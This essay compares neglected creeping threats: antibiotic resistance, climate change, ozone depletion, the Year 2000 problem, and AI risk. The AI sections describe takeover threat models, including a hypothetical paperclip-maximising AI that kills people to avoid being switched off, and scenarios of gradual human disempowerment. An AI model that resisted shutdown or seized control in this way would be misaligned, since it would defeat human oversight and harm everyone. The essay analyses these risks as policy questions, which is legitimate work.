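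Resistance begins with chance mutations. Suppose a patient has a billion bacteria and one in a million can survive a certain drug. The drug kills all but 1,000 of them. Usually the immune system finishes off the survivors. If it fails and they double every hour, there will be a billion again in about 20 hours, nearly all of them resistant. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species, so a dangerous species can acquire a gene from a harmless one in the same gut.

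The more antibiotics people use, the more often bacteria become resistant to them. Consumption rose by 65% in 76 countries between 2000 and 2015, according to Baekkeskov and colleagues, and farmers give their animals at least 60,000 tonnes a year, partly to make them grow faster. Resistance to tetracycline, introduced in 1950, took nine years to emerge, while resistance to ceftaroline, introduced in 2010, took less than a year.

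Resistance genes spread more easily than outbreaks do. In 2007 doctors found a gene that protects bacteria against carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, in a patient infected in India. Within about six years it had reached the High Arctic. Many people carry resistant bacteria without falling ill, and serious infections are most common among people who are already weak or who live with dirty water. From 2016 to 2018, Pakistan reported 5,274 cases of typhoid that resisted most of the usual drugs, but Britain and the United States had only six, probably because clean water stopped the disease from spreading there. The next outbreak may involve a different species of bacteria in a different country, so few people see the two outbreaks as parts of one problem.

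Deaths from antibiotic resistance are also hard to identify. Cancer patients, for example, have nearly twice the usual risk of a resistant infection, but when one dies, the death certificate may list cancer, pneumonia or sepsis without mentioning resistance. Even a complete certificate often couldn't show whether resistance caused the death. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients with resistant infections die, and 23 of those 30 would have died of the infection even if the drugs had worked. Resistance then caused seven deaths, but nobody can say which seven. Researchers estimate that 4.71 million deaths worldwide in 2021 were associated with resistant infections and that resistance caused 1.14 million of them, a similar proportion.

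Climate deaths are statistical in the same way, since nobody can say which victims of a heatwave would have survived in a cooler climate. But journalists can report a heatwave or a flood as an event. *The Antimicrobial Resistance Pandemic* (American Society for Microbiology, 2024) points out that resistance has had no moment like the arrival of COVID-19, which divided everyone's life into before and after.

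### Measuring the gap in attention

*The drivers of global attention in complex and creeping crises* (Zaman, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Roskilde University, compares how much attention experts, politicians and the public give to climate change and antibiotic resistance. Zaman counted academic papers, tweets, Google searches and campaign groups, and searched 10,000 randomly chosen newspaper articles on each threat for telling phrases. The table gives some of the results.

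| Measure | Climate change | Resistance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers in the Web of Science database | 300,000 | 81,708 | 3.7 |
| Google search interest, 2005–2022 (relative index) | 36 | 3 | 12 |
| "Protest" in 10,000 articles | 176 | 12 | 15 |
| Twitter users, November 2019 to January 2022 | 1,280,641 | 40,931 | 31 |
| Tweets, same period | 4,562,440 | 89,487 | 51 |
| "Experts warn" in 10,000 articles | 25 | 61 | 0.4 |

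The gap is much smaller among experts than among the public, and newspapers used "experts warn" more often about resistance than about climate change. The gap on Twitter exists mostly because more people tweeted about climate change. Those who did posted an average of 3.6 tweets on it, compared with 2.2 for those who tweeted about resistance.

The two issues also drew different kinds of people. Twitter users mentioned the activist Greta Thunberg's account most when discussing climate change, and WHO's most when discussing resistance. Every individual Zaman examined in the resistance network was a scientist, a doctor or someone connected with an organisation in the field. More than half of the ministers newspapers quoted on resistance were health ministers. On climate change, newspapers also quoted ministers for energy, agriculture, and even culture and sport.

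These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Zaman searched for "antimicrobial resistance" and "antibiotic resistance", but journalists often write about "superbugs" or name a particular bacterium. The Twitter data also come mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors and health ministers had a more urgent topic to discuss. Still, better search terms are unlikely to find another million users, so a large gap would probably remain.

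Zaman measured attention rather than precaution, and deliberately did not examine whether governments carried out their policies. Attention may be necessary for action on a decades-long problem, as the thesis argues, but it is not enough.

### Protest, quarrels and patients who move on

Zaman argues that a creeping crisis gets lasting global attention only if it has a scientific basis, organised groups, widespread interest and polarisation (people taking opposing sides). Climate change meets all four conditions, while antibiotic resistance fully meets only the first.

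The thesis is weak as a theory. Widespread interest is almost the same thing as attention, so it can hardly explain attention. Comparing two threats that differ on three conditions also cannot show that all three are necessary. The thesis's description of how climate change gained its supporters is more useful.

Climate campaigners could build on environmental and anti-nuclear groups that already had members, money and experience of protest. Many of these groups took up climate change as their earlier causes faded. No comparable movement in medicine was looking for a new cause. Zaman found only about 70 non-governmental organisations working on resistance, about three-quarters of them medical. Baekkeskov and colleagues report that more than 2,000 organisations have observer status at the UN climate talks, and Zaman's count is more than twice as high.

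Baekkeskov and colleagues also cite a Pew survey in which 13 of 26 countries ranked climate change as the greatest international threat and resistance did not appear. Pew asked about a fixed list of threats that did not include resistance, so the result is poor evidence about public opinion. The omission does suggest that the people who wrote the survey had not thought of resistance as an international threat.

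Patients with resistant infections have not formed a movement as people with HIV did. HIV lasts for life, whereas most resistant infections end within weeks, when a drug finally works or the patient dies. Diane Flayhart, who works on resistance at a medical technology company, told ASM that many of the survivors she had interviewed wanted to move on and forget. Many other victims are young children or people in poor countries, who have little influence over the news. The lack of long-term campaigners seems to be one of the more important differences between the two threats, because someone who fears climate change at 15 can still be campaigning against it at 50.

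Zaman's most surprising claim is that polarisation helps. In December 2019, after Time magazine named Thunberg its Person of the Year, Donald Trump tweeted that she should work on her anger management problem, and she changed her Twitter profile to describe herself as a teenager doing so. The exchange set off more than 100,000 tweets and retweets from supporters of both. Antibiotic resistance has prompted almost no such quarrels, apart from a mild dispute over whether farmers or doctors are more to blame. Two members of WHO's social media staff told Zaman that they used Twitter mainly to send out information, and paid attention to others' posts mostly when a well-known person contradicted their advice.

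Polarisation might draw more news coverage to a problem while reducing the precautions a government takes against it. American climate policy has changed sharply from one president to the next, and polarisation is an obvious reason. Zaman acknowledges that many researchers consider polarisation harmful to climate policy and does not try to settle the question.

Disasters also gave climate campaigners concrete examples. Zaman found that newspapers and speakers at climate conferences often linked warming to recent floods and storms, and sometimes even to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which an earthquake caused. Campaigners on resistance usually compare it to climate change, which only replaces one abstraction with another. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, made that comparison in a 2013 report that helped to put resistance on the global agenda. In 2019 she called for protests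 in the style of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that blocks roads. She said of resistance, "This is happening slowly and people adjust to where we are". That is a shifting baseline, but it cannot explain why climate change has drawn more action, because people adjust to warmer weather too.

### Names, panels and targets

"Antimicrobial resistance" is a confusing name. A 2015 WHO survey described by Baekkeskov and colleagues suggests that many people have never heard the term and that many think antibiotics cure colds. Some people think "antibiotic resistance" means that the patient's body, rather than the bacteria, has become resistant. One expert ASM interviewed prefers the term "untreatable infections".

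A better name might help people use antibiotics correctly, but it is unlikely to close much of the gap in action between antibiotic resistance and climate change. Newspapers have used the vivid, easily understood name "killer superbugs" since the late 1990s, and no mass movement has followed.

Climate change has also had a standing scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988. Governments nominate its authors and review each report's summary line by line with the scientists. Zaman thinks that politicians who have argued over the wording become more committed to the result. For WHO's 2015 plan on resistance, by contrast, the director-general chose advisers for their technical knowledge, and they served as individuals. In *The challenges experts face during creeping crises*, Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado conclude that WHO's science-led approach produced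 sound proposals and made resistance better known, but was less successful at getting it onto the global political agenda.

The IPCC's effect is hard to isolate because governments created it when they were already worried about the climate. Global emissions kept rising for decades afterward. The panel has probably done more to keep climate change on the agenda between disasters than to cut emissions directly.

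A single measurable target could make it easier to hold governments to account. Climate policy has limits on warming, and a country can estimate its carbon dioxide emissions quite well from the fuel it burns. Resistance has had a comparable target only since September 2024, when a UN declaration set the goal of cutting deaths associated with it by 10% by 2030. At the 2021 level, that would mean about 470,000 fewer deaths a year. The target covers all deaths in which a resistant infection played any part, so preventing infections counts towards it even if resistance itself does not fall.

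But the number of deaths comes from a statistical model, and many hospitals have no laboratory that can test for resistance. So a health minister may never learn whether a new hygiene programme saved anyone. The target is also too recent to explain why resistance received so little attention before 2024.

### What there is to sell

None of these explanations accounts well for the gap in spending. A simpler one is that people can make money from much of what reduces emissions, such as solar farms.

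A new antibiotic is a poor investment because doctors should reserve it for patients whom nothing else can cure. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop, and doctors give it to 10,000 patients a year at $2,000 each. Sales would take 50 years to cover the development cost, even if the drug cost nothing to make. England's health service has responded by paying companies a fixed yearly subscription, however little of the drug doctors use. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British members of parliament, calls this model world-leading. Most other precautions, such as clean water and hand-washing in hospitals, save lives but give investors little to sell.

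Persuading people to use fewer antibiotics is also harder than persuading them to burn less coal. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an antibiotic takes a small risk with the patient to protect strangers later, and many patients press for the drug even when they have a virus. But people in the poorest countries often die because they cannot get antibiotics, so they need more of them. Baekkeskov and colleagues conclude that the same limit for every country would be unfair. Climate policy has a similar conflict over energy for poor countries, but a village can get its electricity from solar panels, and there is no comparable substitute for antibiotics when a child has bacterial pneumonia.

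### Plans without budgets

Governments have recently copied parts of the approach used for climate change. In May 2026, WHO's members adopted a new global plan on antimicrobial resistance for 2026–2036, according to WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026). The plan puts preventing infections through vaccination, clean water and better hygiene ahead of developing new drugs. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* notes that the plan is not legally binding. Members had expected to settle it in February, but Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia objected to wording that would have made sharing medical technology purely voluntary.

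The scientific panel has taken even longer to set up. A UN advisory group recommended one in 2019, and the 2024 declaration asked for it by the end of 2025. Its launch was planned for 10 December 2025 (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)*) but took place on 7 December 2026, at a ministerial conference in Abuja. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the organisers still have to choose its 30 experts and hope to hold its first full meeting in 2027, which would be 39 years after governments founded the IPCC. The experts will serve as individuals, though governments can suggest questions for them to study. If Zaman is right that the IPCC works by drawing politicians into the argument, the new panel's influence will depend heavily on how large a part governments play in it.

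More countries have national plans against antibiotic resistance than have money to carry them out. Health Policy Watch reports that in 2024 only 10% of countries had set aside domestic funds for their plans, and 29% had costed and budgeted them. Africa's public health agency told the Abuja conference that only a third of the continent's national plans have costs, a budget and a way to monitor progress, and that most African countries are not on track for the 2030 targets (allAfrica, 2026). Poor countries also depend partly on aid. Nigeria's delegate told WHO's members that aid for all purposes fell by about 23% in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record. That same year, the British government decided to end the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and monitoring of resistance in poorer countries.

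More money would not guarantee success. Britain has had three five-year plans and spent over £560 million in four years on its programme against antibiotic resistance. The Public Accounts Committee found that the country had made progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals, but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. The latest plan has lower targets than the previous one. The government classes resistance as a "chronic risk", and the committee doubts that the country could quickly expand its efforts in an emergency.

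In 2026 a group of health researchers suggested learning from pandemic vaccines rather than climate policy. After COVID-19, an international vaccine coalition promoted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines and other medical tools ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 300 days. The researchers credit the mission with uniting governments, companies and scientists around one goal, and think efforts against antibiotic resistance need an equally clear vision.

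A goal measured in days is hard to set for antibiotic resistance because there is no clear first day. Scientists can say roughly when they identified a new virus, but resistance to existing drugs has been spreading for 80 years. Campaigners could count from a smaller event, such as a hospital's first case of a new resistant strain, and set a limit for containing it. That goal would be useful for hospitals but would not cover the overuse of antibiotics that produces such strains. A clear goal has not solved the political problems of pandemics either. In May 2026 governments still could not ratify the pandemic agreement they had adopted a year earlier, because they disagreed about how to share virus samples and the benefits from them.

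### Ozone and the Year 2000 problem

Societies have sometimes taken strong precautions against dangers of their own making. The closest case to climate change is the depletion of the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. The damage built up over decades, and the gases, like carbon dioxide, stay in the air for a long time.

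Governments began to protect the ozone layer before there was much visible damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, and satellite pictures soon showed the "ozone hole" as a dark patch over the continent. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer is expected to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

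The picture of the hole probably sped up the treaty, but it cannot explain the ban on spray cans seven years earlier. That ban was easy because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump. Good substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were not yet on sale in 1987, but chemical companies expected to be able to make them, and the treaty guaranteed buyers. There were also few producers to persuade. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

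Ozone depletion also fits poorly with the idea that a creeping crisis needs polarisation to draw action. Some companies and officials resisted controls, but the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. Lasting public division may keep a problem in the news for decades, but governments dealt with ozone depletion without it.

The Year 2000 problem was just as self-made, but it had a deadline. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would treat the year 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer calculating interest from 1999 to 2000 might subtract 99 from 0 and get −99 years instead of 1. Climate change is both self-made and gradual, but the Year 2000 problem was only self-made, since most of its harm would come on a known date. It therefore allows the two features to be considered separately.

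The programmer Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments then spent about $100 billion on the problem. A company that repaired its own programs kept most of the benefit, so it had less reason to free-ride than it does with emissions.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the preparation was necessary. Italy and South Korea prepared less than the United States but also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, although those countries also used software that foreign companies had already repaired. Some programs did fail. One in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome.

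The table compares the four threats on the features that might explain the difference. The entries are rough judgements.

| Threat | Affordable remedy | Deadline | Few producers | Striking image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes, for most uses | No | Yes | Yes, from 1985 |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes, but laborious | Yes | No | No |
| Climate change | Increasingly | No | No | Sometimes, in disasters |
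| Antibiotic resistance | Only in part | No | No | No |

The only feature that ozone depletion and the Year 2000 problem share is that the people who had to act could afford the remedy. A deadline evidently helps, partly because it ends the argument about when to start, but governments protected the ozone layer without one. Four cases cannot prove that an affordable remedy matters most, particularly when everyone already knows how each turned out.

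However, changes in the response to the other two threats support the same explanation. Climate finance grew as solar and wind power became cheaper. Britain's progress on antibiotics has come mainly on farms, where vaccines and cleaner barns can often replace the drugs, while hospital patients with blood poisoning have no such substitute.

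## Is artificial intelligence arriving gradually, and is it neglected?

People who think the world takes too few precautions against artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with a sudden external threat. In the 2014 article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that people were treating AI more or less that way.

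Russell later used the example of a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he asked whether people who detected it would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. He thought they would begin a worldwide emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, offered a third comparison in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Each of them is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they think ten times as fast as people in other countries. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use its people, and whether it would cause mass unemployment even if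 it was peaceful. Amodei thinks a competent adviser might call it the most serious threat in a century.

### What the comparisons assume

Each comparison relies on the premises that people would take great precautions against the imagined arrival and that AI resembles it in the ways that matter. If both are true, anyone who is calm about AI is being inconsistent.

The first premise is plausible but untested, since astronomers have never found a large asteroid that was certain to hit Earth. Governments would have good selfish reasons to deflect one. But Congress ordered a search for dangerous asteroids in 2005 and provided no money for it, so people may do much less about a danger that is possible but not certain.

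The second premise is weaker, partly because AI brings benefits, which Hawking and his co-authors thought could include an end to war, disease and poverty. Slowing AI, unlike deflecting an asteroid, could therefore mean giving up something valuable. Suppose a million people would die during a year's delay whom new medicines would have saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of AI killing all 8 billion of them by more than 1 in 8,000. People who agree on the value of life can still disagree about whether a delay would lower the risk that much.

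Russell replies that there will be no benefits if the risks aren't dealt with. He points to nuclear power, where the world added about a tenth as much capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The example supports him only in part, because the public's unusual dread of reactors probably caused some of the decline. He also notes that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, so there would be no danger to discuss. The benefits are part of the reason the threat exists, as they are with fossil fuels.

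AI also differs from an asteroid in having makers, whom governments can regulate. For example, a law can require a company to test a model before training a larger one. This makes precaution technically easier but politically harder, because the makers can resist. Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that the economist Charles Jones sees the competition between AI companies as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the others will go ahead even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should keep competing.

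Another of Russell's comparisons fits better than the asteroid does. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had said that worrying about superintelligent AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a closer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. In his version, the travellers cause the danger themselves, have good reasons for wanting to go and could still change the plan.

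The third difference is that people disagree about when AI will become dangerous and how likely that is, while both are given in the alien message scenario. Amodei is more careful in the rest of his essay, where he writes that AI as capable as his imagined country could be one or two years away or considerably further off, and that some or all of the risks may never materialise.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined how much of the dispute over AI risk comes from such forecasts. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the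 computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that many people who reject the alien comparison do so because they doubt that AI will become such a threat, not because they would ignore a threat they expected.

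An uncertain threat still deserves some precaution. If the message had a 1 in 10 chance of being genuine, governments should prepare less than if it were definitely genuine, but still a great deal. So the comparisons are mainly useful for challenging the view that no precaution is needed, and can't show how much is enough.

Amodei also asks readers to picture AI's abilities appearing all at once, though he describes them as having risen smoothly for a decade. Three years before he wrote, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and by January 2026 some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to it. Like the graph of frozen and unfrozen winters in the Princeton experiment, his image makes a steady trend look like a sudden shift. It helps people see the total change but leaves out the years in which they could learn and adapt.

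### One blow or many

Whether AI is a gradual threat depends partly on how it would cause a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes. *Decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the best-known example, somebody gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it can use.

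*Accumulative* risk is the possibility that many smaller harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

Gradual harm can make a shock fatal that a society would once have survived. Suppose that a society's resilience starts at 100 points, that small AI harms reduce it by 3 points a year, and that a severe cyberattack removes 40 points. An attack in the first year leaves about 60 points, and the society recovers. After 20 years only 40 points remain, and the same attack destroys it. Survivors might blame the attack, although the small harms did most of the damage.

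Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes others worse. For example, unemployment makes people more receptive to propaganda.

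This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability or say where the critical thresholds lie. The scenario depends heavily on how well societies repair themselves. In the example above, a society that regained 3 points a year would stay at 100 no matter how long the small harms continued.

The scenario is not especially slow either. Losing 40% of jobs over the 15 years from 2025 to 2040 is a decline of about 3.3% a year, just above the 2–3% at which Rejeski thought change starts to attract public notice. Amodei predicts much faster change, with AI disrupting half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If half of those jobs disappeared over five years, the decline would be about 13% a year, which would be hard to miss.

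### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat that requires neither a hostile AI nor a triggering event. It observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

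If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, those who run companies and governments will need other people less. Wages will fall, so people will have less to spend, and businesses will respond less to what they want. Governments will begin to rely on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. If police and armies were automated, governments would also no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

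Competition could keep the process going even if many people disliked it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to hand control to AI makes sense to whoever makes it. People as a whole could lose control of where their society was heading even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

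People may vote for policies that protect their incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues think such policies can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will no longer be poor, but they will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

The early stages could be pleasant. Output might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve, while people had less and less say in what happened. Later, if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, many could struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy. Standard statistics would give little warning, so Kulveit and colleagues propose new ones, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and its share of national output. Such records could give people a fixed baseline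 for measuring disempowerment, as thermometer readings do for warming.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people will lose control if they are needed less. Pensioners and children contribute little labour, yet many countries treat them well, in part because other people care about them and pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers and taxpayers still have the power to insist on that treatment. Nobody has seen a society in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so there is no direct evidence either way.

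### Would people stand by?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the harms, he argues, but not feedback that would slow them. People have often organised to resist new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

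Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has stronger rules and social protection than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over its companies. He therefore thinks a single smooth slide into disempowerment everywhere is unlikely.

He introduces the term *social singularity* for an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI. If enough people believe that superhuman AI is coming, they may protest, vote for restrictions or start a conflict before it arrives. Their actions could then prevent the breakthrough they expected. On this view, people can react suddenly even to a technology that develops gradually.

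The criticism is fair to Kasirzadeh's scenario, where there is little organised opposition. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider how governments and voters might push back and why they might fail. Jedlička's historical examples make it unlikely that people would be passive, but they do not show that resistance works or that anyone would act in time. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

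### Does slow progress leave time for safeguards?

Other writers consider gradual progress a reason not to worry. Michael Shermer argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017) that AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left plenty of time to build in safety checks at each stage. He quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, who suggested that humans would notice a takeover coming and turn the computers off.

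Amodei's account of the past few years suggests that Shermer's point about slow development is out of date. Shermer's other main argument does not depend on speed. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who thought a disaster would require a chain of five events. People would have to build AI as intelligent as humans, the AI would have to understand how it works, improve itself and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. If each event had a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. Even 3% would be an enormous risk if the outcome was extinction, and accumulative harm does not require most of these steps.

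LeCun's version is stronger because it explains how the safeguards would develop. According to Koçak and colleagues, he expects developers to improve AI step by step and to find countermeasures as problems appear. A person's AI assistant could block another AI's attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead.

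This would work best against harms that are visible and reversible, such as a new kind of fraud. It would work less well against disempowerment, because countermeasures against faulty AI don't address an AI that does its job well and leaves people with less influence. It would also fail if a problem takes longer to fix than the time remaining.

AI progress has been gradual so far, but it may not stay that way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first help programmers, then handle parts of research projects, and finally carry out whole projects on its own. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Progress could speed up sharply if AI can design better AI, although the academics were more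 sceptical of this than researchers at the leading companies. The 25 were not typical of the field, since the interviewers had invited 182 people and found some participants through an AI safety training programme.

Even steady progress could look sudden to people outside AI companies. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. Schmidt assumes that humans would notice, but perhaps only those who work at a few companies would.

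### AI on the five differences

The table scores decisive and accumulative AI risk separately because a single score would not fit both on the five differences between climate change and asteroids. It includes gradual disempowerment under accumulative risk. The scores are again rough judgements.

| Threat | Gradual or sudden | Self-made or external | Familiar or exotic | Undated or dated | Tied to benefits or purely harmful |
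|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive AI risk | Sudden, after years of visible progress | Self-made | Exotic | Undated | Tied to benefits |
| Accumulative AI risk | Gradual | Self-made | Mostly familiar | Undated | Tied to benefits |
| Climate change | Gradual | Self-made | Familiar | Undated | Tied to benefits |
| Asteroids | Sudden | External | Exotic | Dated, once astronomers know the orbit | Purely harmful |

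Accumulative AI risk matches climate change in every column. Decisive AI risk resembles an asteroid in being sudden and exotic, but it matches climate change in the other three columns. The alien and asteroid comparisons therefore fit decisive risk better, but they still leave out much of what makes precaution difficult.

The two AI risks are also useful to compare, because they come from the same technology and differ in only two columns. If people neglect gradual threats, they should pay less attention to accumulative risk than to decisive risk. Research on existential risk fits this prediction. Kulveit and colleagues write that abrupt takeovers and deliberate misuse have motivated most of the work, and Kasirzadeh describes the decisive view as dominant.

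This supports the claim only moderately. Neither paper gives a count, and researchers may have concentrated on abrupt takeover because they thought it more likely or easier to study. Many other researchers have worked on gradual harms such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, but they usually treat them as social problems rather than threats to civilisation, and few have studied how these harms might add up.

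### How much is enough?

Spending on precautions is easier to compare across threats than rules are, though American politicians and company leaders also argued over new AI rules in 2026. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how much to spend on AI safety. Jones starts from the $10 million that the US government generally uses as the value of one life when it writes safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the yearly output per American of about $86,000. Spread over the 20 years in which the danger might arrive, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of output, which Jones rounds to 5%.

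That would be worth paying only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which spending is only partly effective. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even without counting future generations. Gilson puts this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, its timing and the effect of spending. The best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would have achieved nothing.

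At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending the $310 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 11,000. But nobody knows whether it would lower the risk that much. Safety research has a limited number of trained people and good ideas, so doubling its budget might mostly raise salaries.

Spending on AI development is already near Jones's figure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

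No comparable total exists for safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and calls the investment in such jobs a rounding error compared with the money for making AI more powerful. If the flight carries 300 people and each costs $1 million a year, including computing, the total is $300 million, or about 0.1% of private investment. Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

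A small share does not by itself prove neglect, because developing a technology often costs far more than making it safe. Comparing AI with other threats is more informative. The $300 million is a guess, but it happens to equal what Congress gave NASA's asteroid telescope for 2026. The table shows this amount, and a total ten times as large, divided by the expected deaths per year at different levels of risk. It assumes that AI would either kill all 8 billion people within the next 20 years or kill nobody.

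| Chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years | Expected deaths per year | $300 million divided by deaths | $3 billion divided by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 million | $75 | $750 |
| 0.01% | 40,000 | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 400 | $750,000 | $7.5 million |

The telescope costs about $3.3 million per expected death. Spending on AI safety would match that only if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 4 million with the smaller budget, or 1 in 440,000 with the larger one. If the risk is higher than that, AI gets less precaution than asteroids. If the risk is 1%, AI safety also gets far less per expected death than the $5,600 per American death that the CDC's main programme spends on antibiotic resistance.

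This comparison has the same faults as the previous one, and a few of its own. Astronomers can check how often asteroids hit, but the 1% chance of extinction from AI is a judgement. Safety spending is also hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Including all such work could raise the total well above $3 billion, but even $30 billion would come to only $7,500 per expected death if the risk were 1%.

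### Worried, but about other things first

American polls from September 2026 clearly support the view that people neglect AI despite worrying about it, rather than because they are unworried. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 11% were not concerned at all. The poll came after warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figures.

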